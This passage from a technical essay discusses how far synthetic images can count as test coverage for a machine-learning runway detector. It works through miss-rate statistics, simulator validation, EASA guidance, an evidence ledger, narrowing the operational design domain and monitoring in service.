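Suppose the detector misses 12 of 100 real runways in a hazy cell and 60 of 1,000 synthetic ones. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance. Rendering a million synthetic images would barely narrow that margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 real ones.

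In the runway example, real images fill 16 of the 120 admissible cells, which gives 16 such comparisons. If the synthetic miss rate is consistently about half the real one, the developer could correct for this by doubling the synthetic rate. If the ratio varies from 0.2 to 3 across cells, even a ranking of the conditions by synthetic miss rate may be wrong.

### Measuring distance in feature space

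A comparison in feature space doesn't need matched scenes or even a trained detector. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses such a comparison to check images that a program has altered to show adverse conditions. For each condition, it tests whether the altered image lies closer than its original to real images of that condition.

This is a sensible minimum, but an altered image can move closer to the real ones and still be much too far away. Suppose a clear photograph is 10 units from the real hazy images, its altered version is 7 units away, and real hazy images are typically 3 units from each other. The altered version passes, although it is more than twice as far from the real hazy images as they typically are from each other.

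In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) couldn't pair images from their simulator of aircraft approaches with real ones. Confidentiality limited their access to recordings from real flights, so they used the real images in LARD and frames from YouTube videos. For many of these, they didn't know the camera's geometry or the aircraft's position. They instead sorted real and simulated images into coastal, desert, mountainous and urban airports. A network converted each image into 384 numbers, and a second program reduced these to a point on a two-dimensional map. A simulated desert approach passes if it lies closer to real desert approaches than to those of at least two of the other three categories.

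The test is easy to pass. If scenery had no influence on where an image landed on the map, the image's own category would still rank first or second out of four about half the time. In a stricter version, Zhu and colleagues merge coastal and urban airports and require the image's own category to beat both of the others, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. Both versions only compare distances, so every simulated image could lie far from every real one and still pass by being slightly closer to the right category. The test provides some evidence about the airport's surroundings, but very little about whether the runway markings are visible in rain. The researchers don't present it as a safety threshold, and they state that their simulated data doesn't replace validation on real flights.

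### Why realistic pictures can still mislead

People judge a picture by the scene as a whole. A runway at 3 km is about 13 pixels wide in an image 1,024 pixels wide, and a reviewer may not notice that its edges are too sharp or that the noise is missing, but the detector's result may depend on those pixels. In a related example, Song and colleagues advise caution in using MPI Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, for algorithms that depend on the laws of physics. Its image statistics resemble those of natural films, but its scenes often ignore physical constraints.

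Automatic measures of image quality have similar weaknesses. The widely used FID compares only the average and the spread of two sets of image features. If a simulator leaves out the runway lights in 1% of its pictures, and this moves the features of those pictures by a distance d, the average moves by 0.01d. FID squares this, giving 0.0001d². The fault barely changes the score, but it could account for every failure in the cells it affects. Hagn also found that training on a dataset with a better FID could produce a network that does worse on real images.

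*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve measures, computed on 21 synthetic datasets, with published results on real images. The best single measure, LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a neural network, had a correlation of 0.585 with those results and so accounted for about a third of their variation. Leaving out one group of four datasets lowered its correlation to 0.27, and a different measure was then best, at 0.34. A combination of two measures reached 0.83 on the data used to fit it, but when it was fitted on some groups of datasets and tested on others, the correlation was negative in 19% of cases. The audit concerns usefulness for training, which is less demanding than estimating failure rates.

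In one of Safaei and colleagues' results, similarity and overlap give opposite results. Similarity (SSIM) compares the generated image with the rendered picture that the generator was supposed to imitate, and overlap compares the drivable areas in the real and generated images.

| Generator | Similarity to the intended picture | Overlap of drivable areas |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Tuned to preserve the steering model's evidence | 0.25 | 0.58 |

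The second generator had the highest overlap of all ten, although the researchers classed it as a failure because its pictures were poor. Perhaps the model marks much the same area of road whenever it can recognise little else. If so, the high overlap, like the high similarity, is not evidence of validity.

### The label-to-image argument

In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to extend a paired test to scenes that nobody has photographed. Their argument has five steps.

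1. Take real test images with a label map, which gives the class of every pixel.
2. Have a generative model paint a new image from each label map, so that every photograph has a synthetic twin with the same labels.
3. Run the model under test on both. If its scores rise and fall together, results on painted images say something about real ones.
4. Build new scenes in a simulator, keep only their label maps, and have the same generative model paint them.
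5. Test the model on these images. Label maps from a simulator resemble real ones more than simulated pictures resemble photographs, so the evidence from step 3 should carry over.

They tried this with a network and a generator both trained on Cityscapes. The correlation between the scores on real and painted versions was 0.40 for the 500 labelled validation images and 0.46 for a further 15,000 frames labelled by other networks. It was about 0.7 for cars and for people.

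Rosenzweig and colleagues call 0.7 surprisingly strong, but it supports few conclusions about single images. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the painted versions would put two real images in the right order about 65% of the time with a correlation of 0.46 and about 75% with 0.7, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages over many images should be more reliable. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish the real failure rate, as in the example where the synthetic rate was always half the real one.

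Step 2 assumes that the painted image matches its label map. Hagn considers such generative approaches unsuitable for validation because the picture and its labels may not match. For instance, generators adapted to Cityscapes often add the Mercedes star from the bonnet of the car that recorded the dataset. When a model's output differs from the labels, the developer can't easily tell whether the model or the picture is wrong.

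For a synthetic image to stand for a real one, the model must also fail in the same way on both versions, not just equally often. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's output whether the input was real or synthetic, and it did so fairly easily. It was even more accurate when it was given only the model's errors. The better-quality synthetic images in the larger set were harder to distinguish from real ones.

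The assumption in step 5 is the hardest to defend. The researchers created 100 random video scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used the generator to turn their label maps into images. The model's mIoU on these images was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the images generated from the 500 real label maps. The types of error also changed. The simulated streets may have been harder for the model, or the generator may have worked poorly on label maps unlike those it was trained on. One image contained an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign. Without real photographs of the simulated streets, nobody can separate the two explanations.

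A more basic limitation for ODD coverage is that a label map contains no weather or light, so a dry runway at noon and a wet one at dusk have the same label map. The researchers varied both conditions in CARLA but passed only the label maps to the generator, so none of that variation reached the generated images. The argument can therefore support tests with new arrangements of familiar objects, such as a child stepping into the road. It can support tests in new weather or light only if the generator also receives those conditions as input and real images exist to check how it handles them.

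### How many real images a failure rate takes

A developer who distrusts the synthetic images can try to do without them. The 59 failure-free trials per cell calculated earlier rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence. For any other rate p, the same reasoning requires n independent trials, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure in one cell | In 120 cells |
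|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 7,080 |
| 1% | 299 | 35,880 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 359,400 |

The testing would take fewer flights than trials, because one approach passes through all four distance bands. The 120 cells contain 30 combinations of light, weather and surface, so 7,080 trials would take 1,770 approaches if the conditions stayed the same throughout each one.

Even this is optimistic, because a detector with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 59 trials without a failure only 55% of the time. About 54 of the 120 cells would therefore need more testing although nothing was wrong with them. A cell with one failure needs 93 trials instead of 59. The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately, so if the failure rate were 5% everywhere, about six cells would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident about all 120 cells at once, the developer would need 152 trials without a failure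 in each, or 18,240 in total.

Synthetic trials are easy to run in large numbers, but the number of real images still limits what the developer can claim. If a model has no failures in 100,000 synthetic images, its synthetic failure rate is almost certainly below 0.01%. If the paired tests show only that the real rate is at most 5 percentage points higher, the developer can claim a real rate no better than about 5%.

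### Cells without real images

All of these tests need real images of the condition, but developers want synthetic images mainly for conditions that have no real ones. In the runway example, the developer can compare real and synthetic results only in the 16 daytime cells. As with the control probes, good results there don't show that the simulator is accurate in the other 104 cells.

Using one simulator for both training and test images makes this problem worse. Suppose the simulator draws runway lights as sharp white dots, while a real camera records them as blurred and overexposed. A detector can learn to find the dots and then pass every synthetic night test, because the test images contain the same error. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on X-Plane images seems to have learned the simulator's look in much the same way.

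A developer can therefore train on one simulator and test on another, but the two have to be different enough. In the same experiment, detectors trained on ArcGIS and on Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's images, probably because both programs lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain. Good results across these two simulators are therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned more than their shared style. Even very different simulators may both leave out the same thing, such as raindrops on the window in front of the camera.

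One reply is to validate one physical effect at a time. For example, the developer can photograph boards of known contrast at several distances in daytime fog and check that the simulator reduces their contrast as Koschmieder's law predicts. Laboratory measurements can be used to check the simulated brightness of runway lights and the simulated camera noise in the dark. If the simulator reproduces every effect correctly, it is more plausible that it also reproduces combinations nobody has photographed.

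This approach can miss interactions between effects. Koschmieder's law describes fog in fairly even daylight. At night, the fog around each runway light glows, and a simulator that passed the test with the boards may not draw that glow. Camera settings tuned by day may also be wrong at night, when longer exposures add blur and higher sensitivity adds noise.

The developer can also test at the edge of the gap, by collecting real images in late afternoon and around sunset and checking whether the difference between the real and synthetic miss rates grows as the light fades. If the difference is 1 percentage point with the sun 20° above the horizon, 2 points at 5° and 4 points at sunset, the simulator is probably unreliable at night. A constant difference is more encouraging, but it can't rule out an abrupt change after dark, because the detector can still use the painted markings and the edges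 of the runway around sunset, while at night it may have only the lights.

The most convincing evidence comes from a small, targeted collection of real images from inside the gap. Chigot and colleagues tested their detectors on night images, which their real training data lacked. Such a collection can be as small as the 53 scenes recreated in a real car. That example also suggests choosing the images by reproducing the most important rendered cases first.

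A small collection is good at exposing large errors. Suppose the developer flies 20 night approaches after the detector has missed 1% of runways in the synthetic tests. The chance of seeing no misses is less than one in a thousand if the real miss rate is 30%, but 12% if the real miss rate is 10%. If the detector finds all 20 runways, the developer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 14%.

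In the runway example, the 20 approaches also have to cover ten combinations of weather and surface at night, which leaves two for each. It would be better to concentrate them where the simulator's accuracy is most in doubt, such as on wet runways that reflect the lights, and to make no numerical claim about the rest. Some conditions are too dangerous for even two approaches. For those, the developer has to rely on checks of single effects and on tests at the edge of the gap, or exclude the condition from the ODD.

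## Presenting synthetic coverage to a certification authority

After testing the detector, the developer has to persuade an authority that the evidence is good enough. No binding aviation rule yet specifies how many cells a dataset must cover, or how many of them may contain only synthetic images. EASA's guidance on data is fairly detailed, but it leaves much of this for the developer to propose and defend.

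### What EASA asks for

EASA's current guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. The paper sets numbered objectives and describes "anticipated means of compliance", the methods EASA expects to accept. Five of these objectives matter most for coverage.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Consequence for synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set requirements for data quality, including completeness, representativeness and traceability | The requirements cover all training, validation and test data |
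| DM-01 | Collect data that matches the ODD | Synthetic data may complement real data that is incomplete or unrepresentative |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements | Test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate | The test set has to cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Confirm that testing of the trained model is complete | Testing has to cover all pairs of ODD parameters |

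EASA allows synthetic test images but treats real ones as the norm. It gives the example of using synthetic images to test at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, where flying is dangerous. Landing at dusk is routine, so a developer whose dusk images are all synthetic can't rely on that example and has to justify using them separately.

EASA makes one exception, for surrogate models, which are networks that imitate another calculation. Their test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. This makes sense when the network is meant to reproduce that model's output, because the output is then the correct answer. A simulated runway image can't serve as the reference in the same way, because the detector has to work on real camera images.

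LM-16 could refer to pairs of parameters or pairs of their values. The runway example has four parameters, which form six pairs, and 71 admissible pairs of values. Stefani and colleagues take the objective to mean pairwise combinatorial coverage, which requires tests of all 71. This is the safer reading, because otherwise a developer could report results for light and weather without testing rain at night. Under either reading, the developer has to measure the model's performance, and training images don't count toward the objective. Objective IMP-12 repeats the requirement for the finished component, so the developer should expect to run the test images again on the flight hardware and software.

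EASA asks for a case-by-case assessment of completeness that uses several methods and, usually, a lot of expert judgement. Counting the data in each box of the parameter space is only one such method. Stefani and colleagues describe the aim as evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, which no count of listed conditions can provide. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties of an ODD but gives developers no format or method for describing one. Developers therefore have to propose a format as well as fill it in.

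### Binding rules, proposals and research

Aircraft certification in the EU is governed by binding law, namely the Basic Regulation on aviation and the rules under it. The EU AI Act is also binding, but it affects aviation mostly indirectly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act relies on sector legislation to introduce AI requirements for civil aviation and motor vehicles. The Act's duties for high-risk AI in products under sector legislation apply from August 2028. The documents that deal with machine-learning data in aircraft have less legal force.

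| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed AI rules | Consultation closed, responses pending | Proposal |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published | Guidance |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Future industry standard |
| CoDANN, CoDANN II, ForMuLA, MLEAP | Published | Research reports |

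EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. On its page for the proposal, EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or team with people. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says organisations will have to ensure that their training, validation and test data accurately represent the operating conditions.

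These requirements are general. A second proposal will connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, that proposal may amend the rules for aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

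The concept paper is not law, and EASA says it is not definitive guidance. But EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that addresses a particular matter in one certification project, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. Objective numbers may differ between documents. Christensen and colleagues, for example, list DM-07 with a second label, SU-DM-06. A submission should therefore cite the concept paper's issue as well as the objective number.

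ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, is a joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. It is meant to describe how to develop and assure aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. More than a year later, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without them.

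Research reports offer useful methods, but they don't commit an authority to anything. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) states that it is not binding advice and creates no expectations about future certification, although EASA staff helped write it. In ForMuLA, also a research report, EASA and Collins recommend counting the examples in each part of the ODD. A developer can use that check but can't cite the report as proof that EASA will accept the result.

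### Simulation rules for road vehicles

Car makers also work with both binding and voluntary documents. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, treats a dataset rather like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance.

The binding rules on automated driving address simulation more directly than EASA's data guidance does. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation to verify the safety concept if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario and compare its results with physical tests. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires a broader credibility assessment that covers what the simulation tools can do, how accurate they are, how competent their users are, and whether the tools suit the ODD.

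Aviation developers could usefully follow the same order and validate the simulator for a condition before using its results there. But a simulator that predicts braking distances well may still render wet asphalt inaccurately. For a camera system, validation therefore has to include comparing the detector's responses to synthetic and real images.

### Whether synthetic coverage should count

The practical case for accepting synthetic coverage is that EASA wants the test set to cover the whole ODD, which is hard to do with real images alone. In the runway example, even 59 failure-free trials per cell would take at least 1,770 real approaches, some in conditions too dangerous to seek out. If an authority refused all synthetic images, the developer might leave those cells untested and miss faults that a simulator could have exposed. Rosenzweig and colleagues go further and argue that simulated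 tests can support claims about scenes nobody has photographed.

Aviation also has experience with simulation as certification evidence. EUROCAE recently published ED-342, guidance on using simulation to certify the handling qualities of vertical take-off aircraft. Handling simulation is only partly comparable to image simulation, because engineers can measure in flight the movements a handling simulator has to reproduce, but nobody can fully list in advance what a network will respond to in an image.

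The argument against accepting synthetic coverage is that a rendered image counts as covering its cell whether or not it resembles reality. Zhu and colleagues say their simulated approaches don't replace validation on real flights, and Hagn rejects using images from generative models for validation. In the Halldale article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that AI systems must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. The association doesn't discuss synthetic images, but its principle would put the burden of proof on the developer.

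Accepting a combined percentage would also give developers little reason to pay for flights at dusk, because a rendered cell would count as much as a real one. The hardest conditions would then be likely to have the weakest evidence.

Giving synthetic failures more weight than synthetic passes resolves much of this disagreement. The developer should have to explain why a detector missed a rendered runway, even if the simulator is imperfect. A successful detection shows little about real flights until real images have confirmed that the simulator is accurate in that condition. An authority can therefore accept synthetic cells as evidence that the developer looked for failures, without assuming that the measured miss rate matches the rate in real flights.

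How much more evidence a certification authority should require depends on what the system does. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Synthetic evidence for dusk conditions may be enough for a display that highlights a runway the pilot can already see, but it is much weaker support for a system that steers the aircraft.

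### An evidence ledger

Unlike a single coverage percentage, a ledger can show these differences. It is a table that records what evidence exists for each admissible cell and what the developer claims from that evidence.

In the earlier count, a simulator filled all 104 cells that had no real images. Suppose instead that the developer has two simulators, and neither can produce acceptable images of night, rain, snow or snow-covered runways. They can both show dusk. Suppose also that the real test images cover the same 16 cells as the real training images. The summary of the ledger then looks like this, with invented shares of approaches:

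| Conditions | Cells | Share of approaches | Test images | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear or hazy, dry or wet | 16 | 60% | Real and synthetic | A miss rate measured on real images |
| Dusk, clear or hazy, dry or wet | 16 | 5% | Synthetic only | A result in simulation |
| Night, rain, snow or a snow-covered runway | 88 | 35% | None | None |

Real coverage is 13% and synthetic-only coverage is another 13%, but the total is 27% rather than 26% because of rounding. The developer should keep separate totals for the training and test sets.

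Behind the summary, each cell needs its own record. For a wet runway at dusk, it might contain:

| Entry | Dusk, clear, wet, 2 to 3 km |
|---|---|
| Boundary of "dusk" | Sun 0° to 6° below the horizon |
| Share of approaches | 0.5% |
| Training images | 0 real, 100 from simulator A |
| Test images | 0 real, 60 from simulator B, at 20 airports |
| Rejected test images | 9, because the runway looked dry |
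| Result | 2 of 60 runways missed |
| Comparison with real images | None at dusk; by day, 5 of 100 real and 3 of 100 synthetic runways missed |
| Claim | Tested in simulation, real miss rate unknown |

The daytime comparison is the closest available check on the simulator, and it is fairly weak. The 2-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, so the real miss rate by day could be over 7 points higher than the synthetic one, and the gap could be larger at dusk.

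The developer's written claim should follow the ledger closely. "The test set covers 27% of the ODD" is true, but it doesn't separate the cells covered by real images from those covered only by synthetic ones. A better version would be: "Real test images cover 16 of 120 cells. Another 16, all at dusk, have only synthetic images, and we have not confirmed the results there with real images. We make no claim about the other 88."

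### Records and tools behind the ledger

EASA asks developers to trace every dataset back to its source and to show that each operation on the data is reproducible. It also asks them to keep the datasets and the tools that transformed them under configuration control, so that it is clear which version produced what. For a rendered image, this means keeping the scenario file, the simulator's version and settings, any random seed, and the record of checks. If a later version of the simulator renders wet runways differently, these records show which cells the developer has to test again.

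Developers can't always trace an image to its original source. Google, for example, doesn't disclose how it combines its satellite photographs. For data from outside sources, EASA lets the developer start tracing at a later stage but asks for an explanation of how the earlier stages were managed. EASA also asks how well the data applies to the period of intended use. A satellite photograph may show markings that an airport has since repainted or moved, so the ledger should include the imagery date where the provider supplies it.

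EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities says an AI-based tool might not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

This seems to apply to a diffusion model that repaints test photographs or a classifier that assigns images to cells. A developer who has people check only one image in twenty has not fully verified the output and may have to qualify the tool. The reasoning applies equally to an ordinary flight simulator, even though it isn't an AI-based tool.

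### Narrowing the ODD

The developer can improve the coverage figure without adding images by removing the 88 empty cells from the ODD. The system would then be meant only for day and dusk, in clear or hazy weather, on dry or wet runways.

| | Original ODD | Narrowed ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible cells | 120 | 32 |
| Cells with real images | 16 (13%) | 16 (50%) |
| Cells with only synthetic images | 16 (13%) | 16 (50%) |
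| Cells without images | 88 (73%) | 0 |
| Pairs with real images | 28 of 71 (39%) | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Pairs with any images | 36 of 71 (51%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |

Coverage rises from 27% to 100%, although the detector and its test images have not changed. Half of the cells still depend on the simulators. The developer could report 78% real coverage by counting pairs. Counting approaches would give 92%, because daytime flights make up 60 of the 65 percentage points inside the new ODD.

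The figure for approaches is the most favorable and the least informative about dusk. If dusk made up 8% of the detector's use, and the detector missed 1% of runways by day and 10% at dusk, about 45% of its misses would occur at dusk. An authority should also ask for the figure by cells.

Narrowing the ODD can still be reasonable, and a system with a small ODD supported by evidence is safer than one with unsupported claims about snow. EASA allows narrowing so that a developer can exclude conditions where the model performs poorly. If the developer instead removes cells because suitable images are lacking, they should say so, because the detector's performance in those cells is unknown.

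In the work on LARD, Cappi and colleagues openly limited their ODD to what their image source and detector could handle, which was reasonable. Restricting it to one runway at a time made the problem easier, but a product with the same restriction would have had few airports where it could land. Bougacha and colleagues later added airports with several runways.

When the runway developer narrows the ODD, the rest of the aircraft has to handle the conditions left out. If the ODD excludes night but the system's operational domain still includes it, another sensor or the pilot has to take over at night. If nothing can, the developer also has to narrow the operational domain and tell the operator not to use the system at night.

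A developer who narrows the ODD because of test results should confirm the remaining cells on new images. Suppose a detector misses 5% of runways in each of 120 cells, and the developer tests it with 30 images per cell. By chance, about seven cells will show four or more misses. If the developer removes those cells from the ODD, the measured miss rate in the rest falls to about 4.4%, but the real rate is still 5%. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, and the same concern applies to changing the ODD.

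### Recognising the edge of the ODD in service

Narrowing an ODD does not protect anyone if the system can keep operating outside it unnoticed. EASA therefore says developers should set requirements at the start for monitoring the ODD, monitoring performance and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee on unseen data requires checking that the inputs fit the expected distribution.

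In the example, 350 of the 1,000 approaches fall outside the narrowed ODD. If a monitor recognises 95% of these, the detector still operates outside its ODD in about 18 approaches. If the monitor also rejects 2% of the 650 valid approaches, it switches the detector off unnecessarily 13 times.

Some boundaries are much easier to monitor than others. The system can calculate the height of the sun from the time and the aircraft's position, so it can recognise night almost perfectly without the camera. If 250 of the 350 excluded approaches are at night, the less reliable part of the monitor has to catch only the other 100, and would miss about five of them. Rain and snow are harder to monitor because a shower can arrive between two weather reports.

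Testing a camera-based rain monitor brings back part of the original problem, because the developer needs images of rain. To be 95% confident that the monitor recognises at least 95% of rainy approaches, the developer again needs 59 independent rainy approaches, and the monitor must recognise rain in all of them. These images are easier to find, though, because they need only a reliable record of whether it was raining, not the aircraft's exact position. Landing videos from the internet may be good enough.

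The developer also has to decide what happens when conditions change during an approach. At 70 m per second, an aircraft that enters a shower 1 km from the runway reaches the runway about 14 seconds later. A warning given as it enters the shower may be too late for the pilot to take over calmly. The monitor should therefore detect showers ahead of the aircraft, for example with weather radar, or the system should stop relying on the detector earlier when showers are nearby.

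Real evidence from flights in service can gradually replace synthetic evidence. The dusk cells cover four combinations of weather and surface, and each approach passes through all four distance bands. If the four combinations were equally common, collecting 59 approaches for each would take 236 dusk approaches, or about 4,700 approaches overall. Hazy, wet dusks are rarer than that, so their cells would take longer. Until enough real approaches have been collected, the developer could limit the detector to an advisory role at dusk.

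EASA's proposed rules would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, which would help to collect this evidence. The rules would not allow a system to learn in service, so the developer would have to retrain the detector offline, test it again and release the new version through a controlled change.

### Questions for an assessor

EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system's operating limits are, whether the evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the developer selected the data, and which evidence needs independent assessment. For synthetic coverage, an assessor can be more specific:

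1. *How did the developer choose the parameters and bins?* A list based only on what the simulator can vary will leave out conditions that matter. The assessor can suggest one that is missing, such as low sun, and ask why.
2. *What is the coverage without synthetic images?* The answer should give separate figures for the training and test sets, and say whether they refer to cells, pairs or approaches.
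3. *Which cells has the developer removed, when and why?* Comparing the first version of the ODD with the latest will show whether poor test results came before the removals.
4. *Do the synthetic images show what the ledger says they show?* The assessor should draw a random sample and judge the conditions without seeing the labels. If 8% of the images are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 92% chance of containing at least one.
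5. *Which real images support the simulator in this particular condition?* "None" is an acceptable answer if the claim for that cell is equally modest.
6. *Did the same simulator supply the training and test images?* If so, the detector may have learned the simulator's errors, and good test results mean much less.
7. *How many separate approaches and airports are behind each result?* Sixty frames from one landing are close to a single trial.
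8. *How did the developer explain the synthetic failures?* Blaming the simulator for a failure requires evidence, such as success on matching real images. If the simulator is unreliable in that condition, its passes there are doubtful too.
9. *How does the system recognise that it has left the ODD?* The developer should have tested this on real examples of the excluded conditions, including changes late in an approach.
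10. *What result in service would make the developer withdraw a claim?* The developer should set this limit before the first flight, cell by cell where possible, and name the person who has to act on it.
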